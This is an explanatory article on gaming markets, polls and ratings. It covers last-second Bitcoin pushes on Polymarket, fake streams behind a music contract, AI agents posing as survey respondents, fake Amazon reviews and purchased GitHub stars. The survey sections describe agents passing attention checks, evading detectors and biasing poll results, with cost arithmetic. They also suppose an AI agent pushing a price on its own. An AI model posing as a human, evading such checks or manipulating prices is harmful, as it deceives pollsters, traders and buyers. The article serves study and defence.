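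More money in the market makes this kind of manipulation more attractive, but it makes pushing the price itself more expensive. Castle notes that a sophisticated operation makes no sense if it can earn at most a few hundred dollars. But trading in Kalshi's music contracts had passed $400 million for the year by late April, and an operator can spread the cost of fake accounts over many bets. Polymarket had a contract on the most-watched Twitch streamer in July, which settled on a public tracker at noon on the last day of the month. Another of its contracts settles on a leaderboard of AI models. Both exchanges also took bets on "mindshare", an AI-generated score of online attention. Garbage Day reports that the score was so easy to manipulate that its makers had to change the ranking system twice before the betting began.

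The expected penalty is the hardest part to estimate. Courts have punished large-scale streaming fraud, and in March one convicted a man whose bot farm had played his AI-generated songs billions of times. Exchanges can also ban traders. Kalshi banned former congressman George Santos for life over his bets on whether he would attend the State of the Union address, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi bans ex-Congressman George Santos for life, alleging insider trading* (2026). Someone who buys fake plays for a stranger's song is harder to connect to the bet than Santos was, and Kalshi can't see those purchases in its own trading records.

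### The same bet every five minutes

We can't judge from one suspicious song how often such pushes succeed. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract provides thousands of cases. Until August, it settled on the Bitcoin price at a single instant. Dai and colleagues at Stanford and Singapore Management University studied 16,073 of these five-minute windows between February 12 and April 8, 2026. They used the public blockchain to track the profits of 243,155 wallets. They also collected Bitcoin trades on Binance for the same weeks and for 100 days in 2025, before Polymarket launched this kind of contract.

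Moving Bitcoin's price could be worthwhile even though the bet is small compared with the Bitcoin market. In a typical window, people traded about 105,000 contracts worth at most $1 each on Polymarket, and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. But Bitcoin typically moved by only 0.066% in five minutes, so a small push in the last few seconds could decide the bet. The push also costs less than its size suggests, because the trader still owns the Bitcoin afterwards and loses only the part of the price move that reverses, plus fees.

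The break-even condition helps explain which windows were worth pushing. In near-even windows with unusually heavy late trading, the less likely side won 65% of the time if the late trades favored it, compared with 41% in normal windows, a gain of 24 cents per contract. The gain was larger for long shots, at 33 cents on a contract that cost less than ten cents.

A large burst of late trading can change the result whatever its motive, so these gains don't prove that the traders meant to manipulate anything. The concentration of the bursts in near-even windows and the quick partial reversal are still better evidence of intent. Dai and colleagues also found that the windows with the most unusual late trading were more common overnight and on weekends, when a given sum moves the price further. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they compared late trading in each window with typical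 trading earlier in the same window, so a quiet window needs a much smaller burst to stand out.

### Who lost the money

Dai and colleagues estimate that ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the windows they classed as manipulated. As a group, these traders lost about $4,700 per manipulated window, compared with about $220 in a normal one. Market makers, who earn money by continually offering to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million in the manipulated windows. The 821 suspected manipulators made their gains from both groups' losses.

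The estimate depends on how the researchers identified manipulators. They counted a wallet as a manipulator's if it had traded in at least five manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 in them. Because one trader's gain is another's loss in this market, removing the most profitable wallets guarantees that the rest show a loss. The totals also leave out fees.

### Longer windows and average prices

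Dai and colleagues propose giving the contract more time before it settles. In their model, traders place one order at a time. Some know whether Bitcoin is worth more or less than the starting price and trade accordingly, while the others buy or sell at random. The manipulator can add one order at the end. If the number of earlier orders is even, the manipulator's order matters only when buys and sells were equal.

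Such a tie becomes less likely with more orders. If 20% of orders come from informed traders, the chance of a tie is 48% after two orders, 20% after ten and 1% after 100. A manipulator can still push the price after 100 orders, but the push will almost never change who wins.

Polymarket's 15-minute Bitcoin contract fits this prediction. It used the same settlement rule as the five-minute contract, but Binance order flow rose by only about 7% in the last ten seconds before settlement, compared with 50% for the shorter contract. The price move did not reverse afterwards.

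The other remedy is the 60-second average price that Polymarket adopted in August, about a month after Bloomberg reported on the study. With this average, a push in the last ten seconds has only a sixth of its former effect. In the 79 days before the switch, late trading against a side with at least a 90% chance of winning was followed by an upset 27% of the time, compared with 0.7% in normal windows. After the switch, the upset rate was 2.5% following such trading and 2.0% in normal windows.

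Profits also fell. The researchers applied their rule to the period before the switch and found 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows. The same wallets made $8,000 in an equally long period after the switch. Part of that drop is unsurprising, because any group chosen for its past profits tends to do worse later, and only 323 of the wallets were still trading. The change in the upsets is therefore more convincing. The researchers found little sign that manipulators had adapted by spreading their trades over the full minute.

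Software is an obvious choice for trading around the clock in the last seconds of five-minute windows, but the wallet records don't show whether any of that software was an AI agent.

### What the law requires

US commodities law bans price manipulation and false reports that affect prices. Ashley Ebersole, a former lawyer at the Securities and Exchange Commission, told Benzinga that creating fake plays to influence a regulated contract probably breaks the ban on false reports. He called paying real people to play a song on their own accounts "a gray area", because the activity is real even if someone else is coordinating it.

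Real trades are harder to challenge because wanting to move a price is not enough to make a trade illegal. In *CFTC v. Wilson*, filed in 2013, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission accused the trading firm DRW of manipulating a settlement price with its bids. The court rejected the claim because the bids were real, other traders could accept them, and they reflected DRW's honest view of what the contract was worth.

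To prove price manipulation, the regulator traditionally has to show that the accused could influence the price, that the price became artificial, and that the accused both caused this and specifically intended it. A price is artificial if it doesn't reflect legitimate supply and demand. Rule 180.1, a newer rule against fraud and deception, lets the regulator prove recklessness instead of specific intent.

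In the "Earrings" case, the deception would be fairly easy to prove once investigators knew who had arranged the plays. Connecting that person to a bet would be harder, and might require payment records and Kalshi's customer data. With the Bitcoin contract, the trades were real, so a defendant could point to *Wilson*. But someone who knowingly takes a loss on Bitcoin to win a side bet would struggle to claim that the trades reflected an honest view of Bitcoin's value. Intent would be harder still to prove if a trader had told an AI agent only to make money and the agent had decided by itself to push the price, so the recklessness standard might matter more in that case.

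Ebersole thinks the exchanges have no liability in the Spotify case because they only provided the venue. Benzinga, which published his view, has a data agreement with Kalshi. Exchanges must still not list contracts that are easy to manipulate. The regulator's staff warned in their March advisory that event contracts settled in cash "may create an incentive to manipulate or artificially influence the data."

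Some members of Congress want to go further. Their BETS OFF Act would ban several kinds of bets, including those on events whose outcome an individual knows or controls. That description clearly fits Santos's bet on his own attendance. It fits a music chart less well because no one person controls the chart, though anyone willing to pay for fake plays may be able to change it for a day.

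## AI respondents in opinion polls

A distorted opinion poll may never be corrected, whereas Spotify took about two days to remove the fake plays that had put "Earrings" at the top of its chart. Nobody earns money by finding a polling error, as a trader does by finding a wrong price, and a pollster who notices nothing odd has no reason to withdraw the result. The result stands until someone asks the question again, which can take months.

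Many polls draw on online panels, large pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys for small payments. A synthetic respondent is an AI agent that fills in a survey as if it were one of these people. Its operator may want only the payments, or may want to change the poll's result.

### An agent with 300 personas

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a synthetic respondent and tested it on the questions researchers use to catch bots and careless people. He reported in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) that it almost never failed them.

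The agent has two parts. One reads the survey page and enters the answers at a human pace. The other is a language model that chooses the answers; the main experiments used OpenAI's o4-mini. For each survey, the program randomly draws a persona with an age, race, gender, education, income, state and party. The model receives this persona, its own earlier answers so that it can stay consistent, and a general prompt of about 500 words with no guidance on particular questions.

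Westwood repeated each main test with 300 personas, and their answers were consistent. Reported rent rose with income. An 88-year-old persona had three children but spent no time at their sports events, because they had grown up. Personas with postgraduate degrees named 95.5% of the US state capitals correctly, compared with 30% for those who hadn't finished high school.

The 20 attention checks came from four published papers and covered following instructions, reading comprehension, logical reasoning and promises to answer carefully. The agent took all 20 as each of 300 personas and failed ten of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also never claimed anything impossible, such as a visit to the moon. Some researchers set tasks that are easy for language models but that most people can't do, such as writing Fortran code. The agent declined 97.7% of these.

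To save time, Westwood generated these answers without the part of the agent that operates the survey page. The 99.8% therefore measures how well the model chooses answers, not how often the whole agent could get through a live website unnoticed. He did document one complete run on Qualtrics, a widely used survey platform.

Completing a survey cost about $0.05 in language model fees. If the survey pays $1.50, the operator keeps about 97% of the payment.

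Westwood then added one instruction, to favour a particular party in the answers while still reporting the persona's own party accurately. Approval of Donald Trump was 34% without the instruction, 98% with the pro-Republican version and 0% with the pro-Democratic one. In a question about the 2028 election, the Republican candidate's share rose from 38% to 97% with the pro-Republican version and fell to 1% with the pro-Democratic one. But in all three cases, 30 to 32% of the personas called themselves Democrats and 23 to 27% called themselves Republicans.

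The stable party figures matter because many pollsters weight their results to match the population's mix of parties. Weighting would cancel much of the effect of many fake Republicans, but it would do little to correct for agents that report an ordinary mix of parties and then all support the same candidate.

Even without any instruction, the personas preferred the Democratic candidate for 2028 by 56% to 38%, a much wider gap than the one between self-described Democrats and Republicans. If a tenth of the answers in an otherwise tied poll came from such agents, the Democrat would lead by almost two points. The agents' behaviour could be correlated in this way without anyone planning it, even if their owners were strangers who each wanted to earn $1.50.

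The same thing can happen in an experiment. Westwood used AI agents to repeat a study that asks whether respondents would support a US military strike on a country, and tells some of them that the country is a democracy. In an earlier replication with people, 50% supported striking a non-democracy and 41% supported striking a democracy. Among the agents, the figures were 57% and 23%. The agents usually guessed what the study was about, and their answers exaggerated the expected effect.

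### Thirty answers

A two-point lead in a poll of 1,500 people is a lead of 30 people, for example 765 to 735. If 30 synthetic respondents join the poll and all support the trailing candidate, the poll shows a tie, and one more puts that candidate ahead. The number of added answers needed for a tie is the lead times the sample size, here 0.02 × 1,500. In a local race with a sample of 400, a two-point lead is eight people.

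The number of agents needed for a tie changes little if the pollster stops at 1,500 answers, so that agents take the places of real people. When agents make up a share f of the sample, the lead becomes 0.02 × (1 − f) − f. This is zero when f is 1.96%, or about 29 answers. The agents also don't all have to choose the same candidate. In Westwood's test, 97% of the pro-Republican agents chose the Republican and 3% chose the Democrat, so a tie would take 32 of them instead of 30.

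Westwood applied this arithmetic to seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. Depending on the poll, 10 to 52 synthetic answers would have changed the leader, and 55 to 97 would have moved the new result outside the poll's margin of error.

The second range is about 45 answers higher than the first, or 2.8% of an average sample. That difference looks like the margin of error pollsters usually report, which applies to one candidate's share. The margin on the gap between two candidates is about twice as wide. With the wider margin, the attack would take roughly 100 to 140 answers, still less than a tenth of the sample.

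Poll averages give some protection, because the other polls dilute a bad one. In Westwood's simulation, an attacker got into five of ten polls, each with 1,500 respondents. Fewer than 30 biased answers per poll were enough to turn a narrow lead in the average into a statistical tie. Thirty answers move one poll's lead by two points, so thirty in each of half the polls move the average by one point. No single poll would stand out, since chance alone often moves a lead by two points.

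That attack takes at most 150 answers, which would cost $7.50 at five cents each. These figures are all calculations, because Westwood did not attack a live poll, and the five cents covers only the language model. An attacker also needs accounts on the panel, and the pollster must invite those accounts to the right survey.

If the pollster invites panel members at random, agents have to make up about 2% of the panel to make up 2% of the sample. On a hypothetical panel of 100,000 members, that means about 2,000 accounts. Fewer would be enough if agents accept invitations more often than people do.

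### One survey or a whole panel

In *Reply to Westwood*, five survey researchers (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) mainly argue that answering a survey is different from belonging to a panel. They say Westwood treats three situations as one. In the first, a person asks a chatbot for help with some answers. In the second, a person gives an agent a survey link and the agent completes the survey. In the third, agents take part in a managed panel by themselves, survey after survey. Westwood demonstrated the second, but his warning about polls depends on something much closer to the third.

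Panels such as Prolific and CloudResearch keep records on their members over time. They can compare a member's behaviour across surveys, check devices and other technical data, and look for unusual patterns across many accounts. Even if an agent answered every question in one survey perfectly, the panel could still detect it because its account has no credible history or because hundreds of other accounts behave the same way. An operator with 2,000 accounts would have to avoid detection until the accounts were invited to the poll.

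This is a strong objection to the idea that anyone can shift a polling average for $7.50. Westwood mentions that attackers would have to create accounts and be sampled, but he leaves that cost out of his headline numbers. Rothschild and colleagues haven't measured the cost either. They call for experiments that place agents in real panels and measure how long they remain, but they don't report any such experiment.

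They also complain that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody can check his central claims. This is only partly fair, because he published the code that generates and analyses the answers but withheld the scripts that enter them into a survey. Other researchers can therefore check the 99.8% figure, but they can't easily test how his complete agent would do against a platform's defences, which is what the dispute is about.

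The reply discloses that Andrew Gordon, one of its five authors, works for Prolific and that David Rothschild used to advise the company. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which had published Westwood's study, rejected the reply in May 2026, and the reply's authors then released it themselves. These facts are a reason for caution about how well the panels' defences work, since outsiders can't inspect them, but they don't weaken the distinction between a survey and a panel, which readers can judge for themselves.

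### How common are AI respondents?

Early in 2026, Westwood and Samuel Frederick published an audit of one platform that used typing speed and pasting to identify AI. They described it as evidence that AI contamination of surveys is "real and substantial". Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood and Frederick did not publish their questionnaire, sampling method or analysis. They also suspect the reported rate of AI contamination is too high, because they see no sign that the audit first used the standard methods for discouraging and filtering out AI answers.

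The missing methods are the more serious problem, because without them nobody can tell what the rate measures. How much the other objection matters depends on what the rate is used for. A researcher who filters the answers will get fewer AI responses, but the unfiltered rate is still useful to someone who wants to know what a platform delivers.

Pasting is also an ambiguous sign of AI use, because a person may paste text from a chatbot, a translation program or their own notes. In a pilot study at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 45% of participants recruited through Prolific copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Rilla, Werner and colleagues described "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45%" of submissions in an early version of their paper, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025). The published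 version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), described the same figure as copying and pasting that suggested "potential" AI use.

The main study blocked pasting and added other checks, and the rates were much lower. About 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste, and 1.6%, or 16 people, included a word from an instruction that only software could see. Only two of those 16 had a low score from Google's bot detector. The estimated share of AI respondents therefore depends heavily on which check a researcher uses.

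Two larger studies in 2026 compared platforms. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Their AI-agent detector flagged 11 to 16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, and 1% or less on every other platform.

Prolific created the detector and paid for the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). In a trial, the detector correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by five kinds of AI agent and all 124 completed by people. With samples of this size, the true error rates could still be as high as about 2.4%, so the 1% rates could arise even if no agents took part.

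Westwood, who declined an invitation to work on the study, told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify it because Prolific hasn't given outside researchers access to the detector. Gordon also told the site that the study used participants with high approval ratings, so the results may not apply to everyone on these platforms.

Gordon concludes that even the flagged answers probably came from old-fashioned scripts rather than AI agents. The answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while three chatbots that took the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. The inference makes sense, but a capable agent that escaped the detector would have looked like an unusually good human respondent.

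Researchers have been too quick to blame bots for poor survey answers before. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a 2022 paper that attributed more than 97% of its questionnaire responses to bots. Later papers argued that most such poor answers come from people.

The other study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), has no known link to a panel company, and all its authors work at universities. The team first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people who took the survey in person. More than 16% of these people failed some of the tests, so using those tests online would have mislabelled many humans as AI. The team kept the five tests that people rarely failed and commercial AI agents often failed, and counted anyone who failed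 at least one as potentially AI.

| Respondents | Number | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
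| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

Only 12 Prolific respondents (6%) failed the tests, a rate not significantly different from that of the people tested in person. If Prolific's human members failed as often as the people tested in person, about 3.7% of its respondents would be AI. The same correction gives 17.6% for the Qualtrics panel. Both figures probably overstate the share of autonomous agents, because people at home can look things up or paste in a chatbot's answer, and nobody in the supervised group did.

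That may also explain why Gordon and colleagues found so much less. A person who pastes an answer from ChatGPT can fail a typing test, even though no agent is operating the browser. Both studies found that MTurk was by far the worst source. MTurk has not accepted new customers since the end of July 2026.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that suspect answers can change a result. They asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people tested in person. Excluding the flagged respondents lowered MTurk's average to 1.22, which was not statistically significantly different from the in-person average.

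### What the checks catch

Zhang and colleagues' five tests caught every commercial agent that worked without human help, even with an improved version of Westwood's prompt. They also caught all six agents that outside experts, who had not seen the survey, designed to escape detection. Unlike Westwood's attention checks, the tests measure how a respondent types and processes the page. But the team did not test Westwood's own software, which imitates human typing, so his complete agent might have done better.

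A seventh agent, whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey, evaded all four tests it faced. For legal reasons, the designer did not try to beat the fifth, Google's bot detector. The agent took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that took people about eight, and each run cost $6.23, compared with a payment of $1.

Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that cost is therefore the main protection against such agents, and that the cost of running AI has been falling fast. They also see a dilemma for researchers, who normally publish their methods, because designers of agents can learn what to avoid from every published set of tests.

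Cost protects a poll only against people who answer it to earn money, because someone who wants to change the result doesn't need to profit from each survey. At $6.23 per run, 30 answers cost $187, which a political campaign could easily afford. Its main difficulty would be getting the panel accounts.

Simpler agents already cost less to use. For *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026), Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues had nine agent setups each take a survey about attitudes to AI 40 times. Three setups combined a freely downloadable model with free software that operates a browser. Two used the same software with a commercial model, and four were fully commercial products. The researchers compared the agents' answers with those of 3,242 people on Prolific.

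None of the survey's 16 pass-or-fail checks caught every agent setup. Google's bot detector flagged two of the commercial agents on every run but rarely caught the free ones. Logging attempts to paste text caught two other commercial agents every time and none of the rest. One hidden instruction caught all five setups that used the free browser software but none of the four commercial products. Every setup failed at least one check, though, so a survey with several kinds of check would have had a good chance of catching most of them.

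Answers in the respondents' own words separated agents from people best. To compare them, Rilla and colleagues turned each text into a list of 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning. For each number j, they took the difference between the human average μ(H, j) and the agents' average μ(S, j), and divided it by the standard deviation σ(j). They then combined the results into one distance:

D = √( Σⱼ [(μ(H, j) − μ(S, j)) / σ(j)]² )

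The median distance was 21.1 for the free setups, 16.9 for the mixed ones and 16.0 for the commercial products. The free agents therefore wrote less like people than the commercial ones, although their timing and other behaviour were more human-like.

The distance for text would be larger than the distance for a rating or a response time even if every term were the same size, because a text contributes 1,024 numbers to the sum and the others contribute one each. A text distance of 16 means that each of the 1,024 numbers typically differs by half a standard deviation, and 21.1 means about two-thirds. These are differences between group averages, so a pollster can't use them to work out how often a suspicious answer would turn out to be an agent's. Many political polls also contain no open questions, which leaves no text to compare.

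With the free models, a completed survey cost only the electricity to run a powerful home computer. The mixed setups cost $0.04 or $0.60 per survey, and the commercial products cost between about $0.05 and $1.81. These figures exclude the computer and setup time. Rilla and colleagues did not show that anyone could make money this way at scale, but their results make it harder to argue that running costs will deter people from using agents. They ran the agents in January and February 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

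Small models can also pass attention checks. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, tested three free models that fit on a single ordinary graphics card. They ran each model 200 times on a survey they had built for the study, and all 600 runs took about three hours. The agents passed both attention checks, one in text and one with images, in every completed run.

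The agents could not see the pictures in the image check, but they could get the answers from the written descriptions that web pages usually include for images. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with neutral labels, the agents still completed the survey but did much worse on the images, with results closer to guessing. This defence was weaker against a model that could see. It also creates a barrier for blind people, who rely on image descriptions to take part. The researchers ran the whole test on their own website, so it does not show whether the agents could have joined a panel.

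### Who gets invited

A poll's exposure to AI respondents depends more on how the pollster recruits people than on the questions. Polls that use river sampling, which recruits whoever clicks on an advertisement or link while browsing, are the easiest target because an operator can send agents to the link. Open-enrolment panels are somewhat harder because agents need accounts and invitations, but the operator can create many accounts and wait for invitations.

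In an address-based sample, the pollster draws homes at random from a list of postal addresses and writes to them, so people can't volunteer. Suppose a pollster writes to 15,000 of the roughly 130 million households in the United States. An operator who somehow controlled the mail at 1,000 addresses would receive about 0.1 invitations on average. Erasing a two-point lead in a poll of 1,500 takes 30 answers. Westwood thinks these samples, and polls that dial random telephone numbers, are probably immune to AI respondents.

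Someone invited to a poll can still let a chatbot write the answers, and many people seem willing to do so. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34% of Prolific respondents said they had used AI for open-ended questions. But each invited person can spoil only their own response, and unless most of them use models with the same political lean, their errors will partly cancel out.

Address-based polls are slower and more expensive than online panels, so pollsters will keep using panels for many questions. Westwood wants panels to disclose how often they check their members, how many surveys each member takes and whether members log in from where they claim to live. Stricter identity checks would help too, but Tchernichovski and Jacoby warn that undocumented workers and political minorities may refuse them, which would make a poll's real respondents less representative.

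## Fake reviews and purchased stars

Pollsters can decide whom to invite, but most review sites accept an opinion from anyone who volunteers one. The number of reviews a push takes follows from the earlier formula for the shift in an average. Raising the average of n reviews from m stars to a target of t takes k five-star reviews:

k = n(t − m)/(5 − t)

A product with 40 reviews averaging 3.7 needs 25 five-star reviews to reach 4.2, and one with 4,000 reviews and the same average needs 2,500. Lowering a score takes fewer reviews, because one star is further from a typical average than five stars are. Eight one-star reviews lower a product with 40 reviews from 4.2 to 3.7.

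Large sites use more complicated formulas. Amazon gives more weight to recent reviews and to reviews from people who bought the product. Suppose each of the 40 old reviews counts a quarter as much as a new one (an invented figure). Together they weigh as much as ten new reviews, so seven new five-star reviews are enough to raise the score to 4.2. But the new reviews lose weight as they age, and once they count the same as the others, the score is back down to 3.9. Recency weighting therefore makes it cheaper to raise a score, but the increase doesn't last as long.

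Checking purchases makes fake reviews more expensive, because someone has to buy the product. However, Amazon counts a rating without a verified purchase once the customer adds text, an image or a video, according to a help page reproduced on the Amazon Seller Forums. Online shops also probably use reviews to decide which products to show first, so fake reviews can attract buyers even if they barely change the average rating.

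### Refunds for five stars

Before language models could write convincing reviews, sellers paid people to write them. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) tracked about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were buying reviews between October 2019 and June 2020.

The researchers found the sellers in private Facebook groups. On an average day in 2020, about 23 such groups were active, with around 16,000 members each, though many people probably belonged to several. Sellers posted pictures of their products and promised a full refund through PayPal to anyone who bought one and gave it five stars. For about 15% of the products, they also offered a payment, which averaged $6.24. They gave buyers search terms instead of a link and asked them to wait ten days before posting the review, so that the purchase would look ordinary to Amazon. Research assistants picked posts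 more or less at random, used the search terms to find the products, and noted when each seller's recruiting began and ended.

These reviews carried Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label, and most of their cost was the product itself. Without an extra payment, one review costs the seller

M + P(s + f + c)

where M is the cost of making the product and P is its price. The other terms are sales tax (s, about 6.6%), the PayPal fee (f, 2.9%) and Amazon's commission (c, 8% for some categories). For a $25 product that costs $15 to make, that comes to about $19. Raising the product with 40 reviews from 3.7 to 4.2 would therefore cost about $480, and the one with 4,000 reviews about $48,000.

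The seller earns $8 on each ordinary sale of this product, so a fake review pays for itself after 2.4 additional sales. If the product costs $20 to make, it takes 8.1 additional sales. Fake reviews are therefore most profitable for goods that are cheap to make relative to their price. Using fake reviews to attack a competitor costs more, because the attacker pays the full price of the competitor's product.

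He and colleagues compared the products with competitors from the same search results. The changes below are relative to the weeks before recruiting began.

| Outcome | First two weeks | Following weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of that week's reviews | +0.11 stars | +0.03 stars (not significant) |
| New reviews per week | about +56% | about +38% |
| Sales rank (lower means more sales) | −23% | −22% |
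| Position in search results (lower is better) | −34% | −35% |

The rating gain disappeared within two to four weeks. Sales stayed higher for longer but fell after the seller stopped recruiting, while the better search position lasted at least two months. One-star reviews then became more common. Among products that had been on Amazon less than 60 days when recruiting began, one-star reviews made up more than 20% of new reviews two months after recruiting ended. This suggests that many buyers felt misled, and it counts against the theory that sellers use fake reviews to get good new products noticed.

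Sellers often cut prices and bought advertising while recruiting reviewers, so the table doesn't show how much of the sales increase came from the reviews. Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020 helped to isolate the effect of the reviews. For 74 products, recruiting had begun around the time of the deletion and added few or no reviews. The other products ended up with a sales rank about 31% lower than those 74, which means higher sales. (The paper gives this reduction as 45.5%, but that is how much higher the 74 products' rank was.) Prices and advertising changed by similar amounts in both groups, so most of the difference probably came from the reviews.

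Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of products with paid campaigns. It seems to have picked out the fake ones fairly well, since the deleted reviews averaged 4.65 stars and the remaining ones 4.24. But the median deletion came 53 days after the review appeared, and the median recruiting campaign lasted only six days, so most sellers had already benefited by then.

### What language models changed

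Writing a review with AI now costs almost nothing. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) lists the prices of OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. At the July 2024 price of GPT-4o mini, generating the text of 2,500 average-length reviews would cost less than a dollar.

On Amazon, though, AI would save little of the $48,000 in the example, because writing was never the main expense and a verified review still requires a purchase. AI makes a much bigger difference on sites that don't ask for proof of purchase, where a fake review needs only an account and some text.

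Amazon blocked or removed more than 275 million fake reviews in 2024, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). Google blocked or removed more than 292 million Maps reviews in 2025 and published over a billion, according to *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026). Google's figure covers reviews that broke any of its policies, not just fake ones, and neither company's total measures how many fake reviews got through.

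### Telling machine-written reviews apart

Readers can't be expected to catch the fake reviews that platforms miss. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), 288 people in the UK each judged whether 50 reviews of home and kitchen products were real or fake. Half were real Amazon reviews from a 2023 dataset, and OpenAI's o1 wrote the other half. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance. They recognized 66% of the real reviews but only 36% of the fake ones.

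Seven language models did no better, with accuracies between 35.6% and 50%. Grok-3 scored 50% by calling every review real. On average, the models caught only 9% of the fakes. Meng and colleagues used just 25 fake reviews and general-purpose models from early 2025. Newer models might detect fakes better, but they can also be used to write them.

People were more suspicious of praise than of criticism, and the fakes they caught most often had high ratings. Readers are therefore more likely to believe an attacker's fake one-star review than a fake five-star one, and the one-star review also moves a typical average further.

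Software trained for the task can do much better, at least on familiar material. In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026) trained a detector on machine-written reviews of businesses, and it reached an F1 score of 99.98% on other reviews from the same collection. (F1 combines the share of fakes a detector catches with the share of flagged reviews that are fake.) The score dropped on a separate benchmark of Reddit posts, news and film reviews. Some detectors can also misclassify short texts, as ABC News reports in *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* The Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues sampled averaged only 30 words.

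### AI wording and missing customers

Even a perfect text detector could show only that a language model wrote a review, not whether a customer had used the product. Someone who bought a kettle and asked a chatbot to tidy up a complaint about it has written an honest review. In the Facebook review trade, people wrote the reviews themselves, and many had never opened the product.

Estimates of how many reviews are machine-written include reviews by honest customers as well as fake ones. *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, 2025) covers 30,000 front-page reviews of 500 Amazon bestsellers. Max Spero works at Pangram, which sells an AI detector, and the detector flagged 909 of the reviews, or 3%. Of the flagged reviews, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the others.

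The "verified purchase" label appeared on 93% of the flagged reviews. Spero acknowledges that many of these may have come from real customers who wanted help with the wording. But the label doesn't prove that they did, since the refunded reviews on Facebook also had it.

Yelp, a review site for local businesses, filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected AI-generated reviews in 2025, a little over 2% of the about 22 million that users contributed. Yelp bans AI-written text even from real customers, so this figure doesn't measure fraud. It also leaves out any AI text that the filter missed.

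Both figures may already be out of date. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an open version of Pangram's detector on a large sample of web pages. The share of .com pages with signs of AI authorship rose from 6.6% in the second half of 2025 to 9.4% in the first half of 2026, though reviews may not have followed the same trend.

### More one-star reviews after new models

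Lerman and colleagues looked for AI's influence in 13.8 million reviews from Trustpilot, a site where customers rate companies, by comparing the seven days before and after OpenAI released a model or cut its prices. They did not try to identify individual machine-written reviews. Because they expected most fake reviews to be unverified, they used verified reviews of the same companies as the control group.

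After these events, the average unverified rating fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones, about the same as one review in every 235 changing from five stars to one. The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. The fall in the average came mainly from new models rather than price cuts, which makes sense if the text was already too cheap for a discount to matter.

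Lerman and colleagues suggest that companies are using AI to attack their competitors. They also consider the effect a lower bound, since Trustpilot had already removed the reviews it identified as fake. But honest customers could have produced the same pattern if better chatbots made it easier to write a complaint. The researchers found no significant change in how long or how similar the reviews were, and they didn't establish who wrote any of them. The results are evidence that new models affect reviews, but much weaker evidence of sabotage.

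The evidence supports the claim that people are using AI to write text, but not that autonomous agents are involved. An agent could in principle open accounts, write reviews and time them to match those of other agents, but neither Lerman and colleagues nor Spero documents a case of this. Yelp closed nearly 2,000 accounts in 2025 for links to review exchange rings and other suspicious activity, but its report doesn't attribute that activity to AI agents.

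### Stars for sale on GitHub

On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, users can give a star to any project, or "repository". Developers look at the number of stars when choosing software, and some investors treat it as a sign that a start-up is doing well. Sellers offer stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100.

He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched for purchased stars in GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024. (The lead author is Hao He, a computer scientist, while Sherry He worked on the Amazon study.) Their detector looks for two patterns:

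- **Low activity.** An account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and is never active again.
- **Lockstep.** A group of at least 50 accounts stars the same ten or more repositories, and each repository gets stars from at least 25 of those accounts within 30 days.

The second rule works because a seller with a limited number of accounts has to reuse them and deliver each order on time. Real users can match either pattern by chance, so the detector ignores repositories with fewer than 50 suspicious stars.

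It found 6.0 million suspected fake stars, 4.9 million of them through the lockstep rule. Sellers' accounts sometimes star popular projects to look normal, so the researchers also looked for repositories that had clearly benefited. To count, a repository needed at least one month in which it received more than 50 suspected fake stars and these made up over half of that month's total. Suspected fakes also had to make up more than 10% of all its stars. In total, 18,617 repositories met these conditions. At the peak in July 2024, they made up about one in six of the repositories that received 50 or more stars that month.

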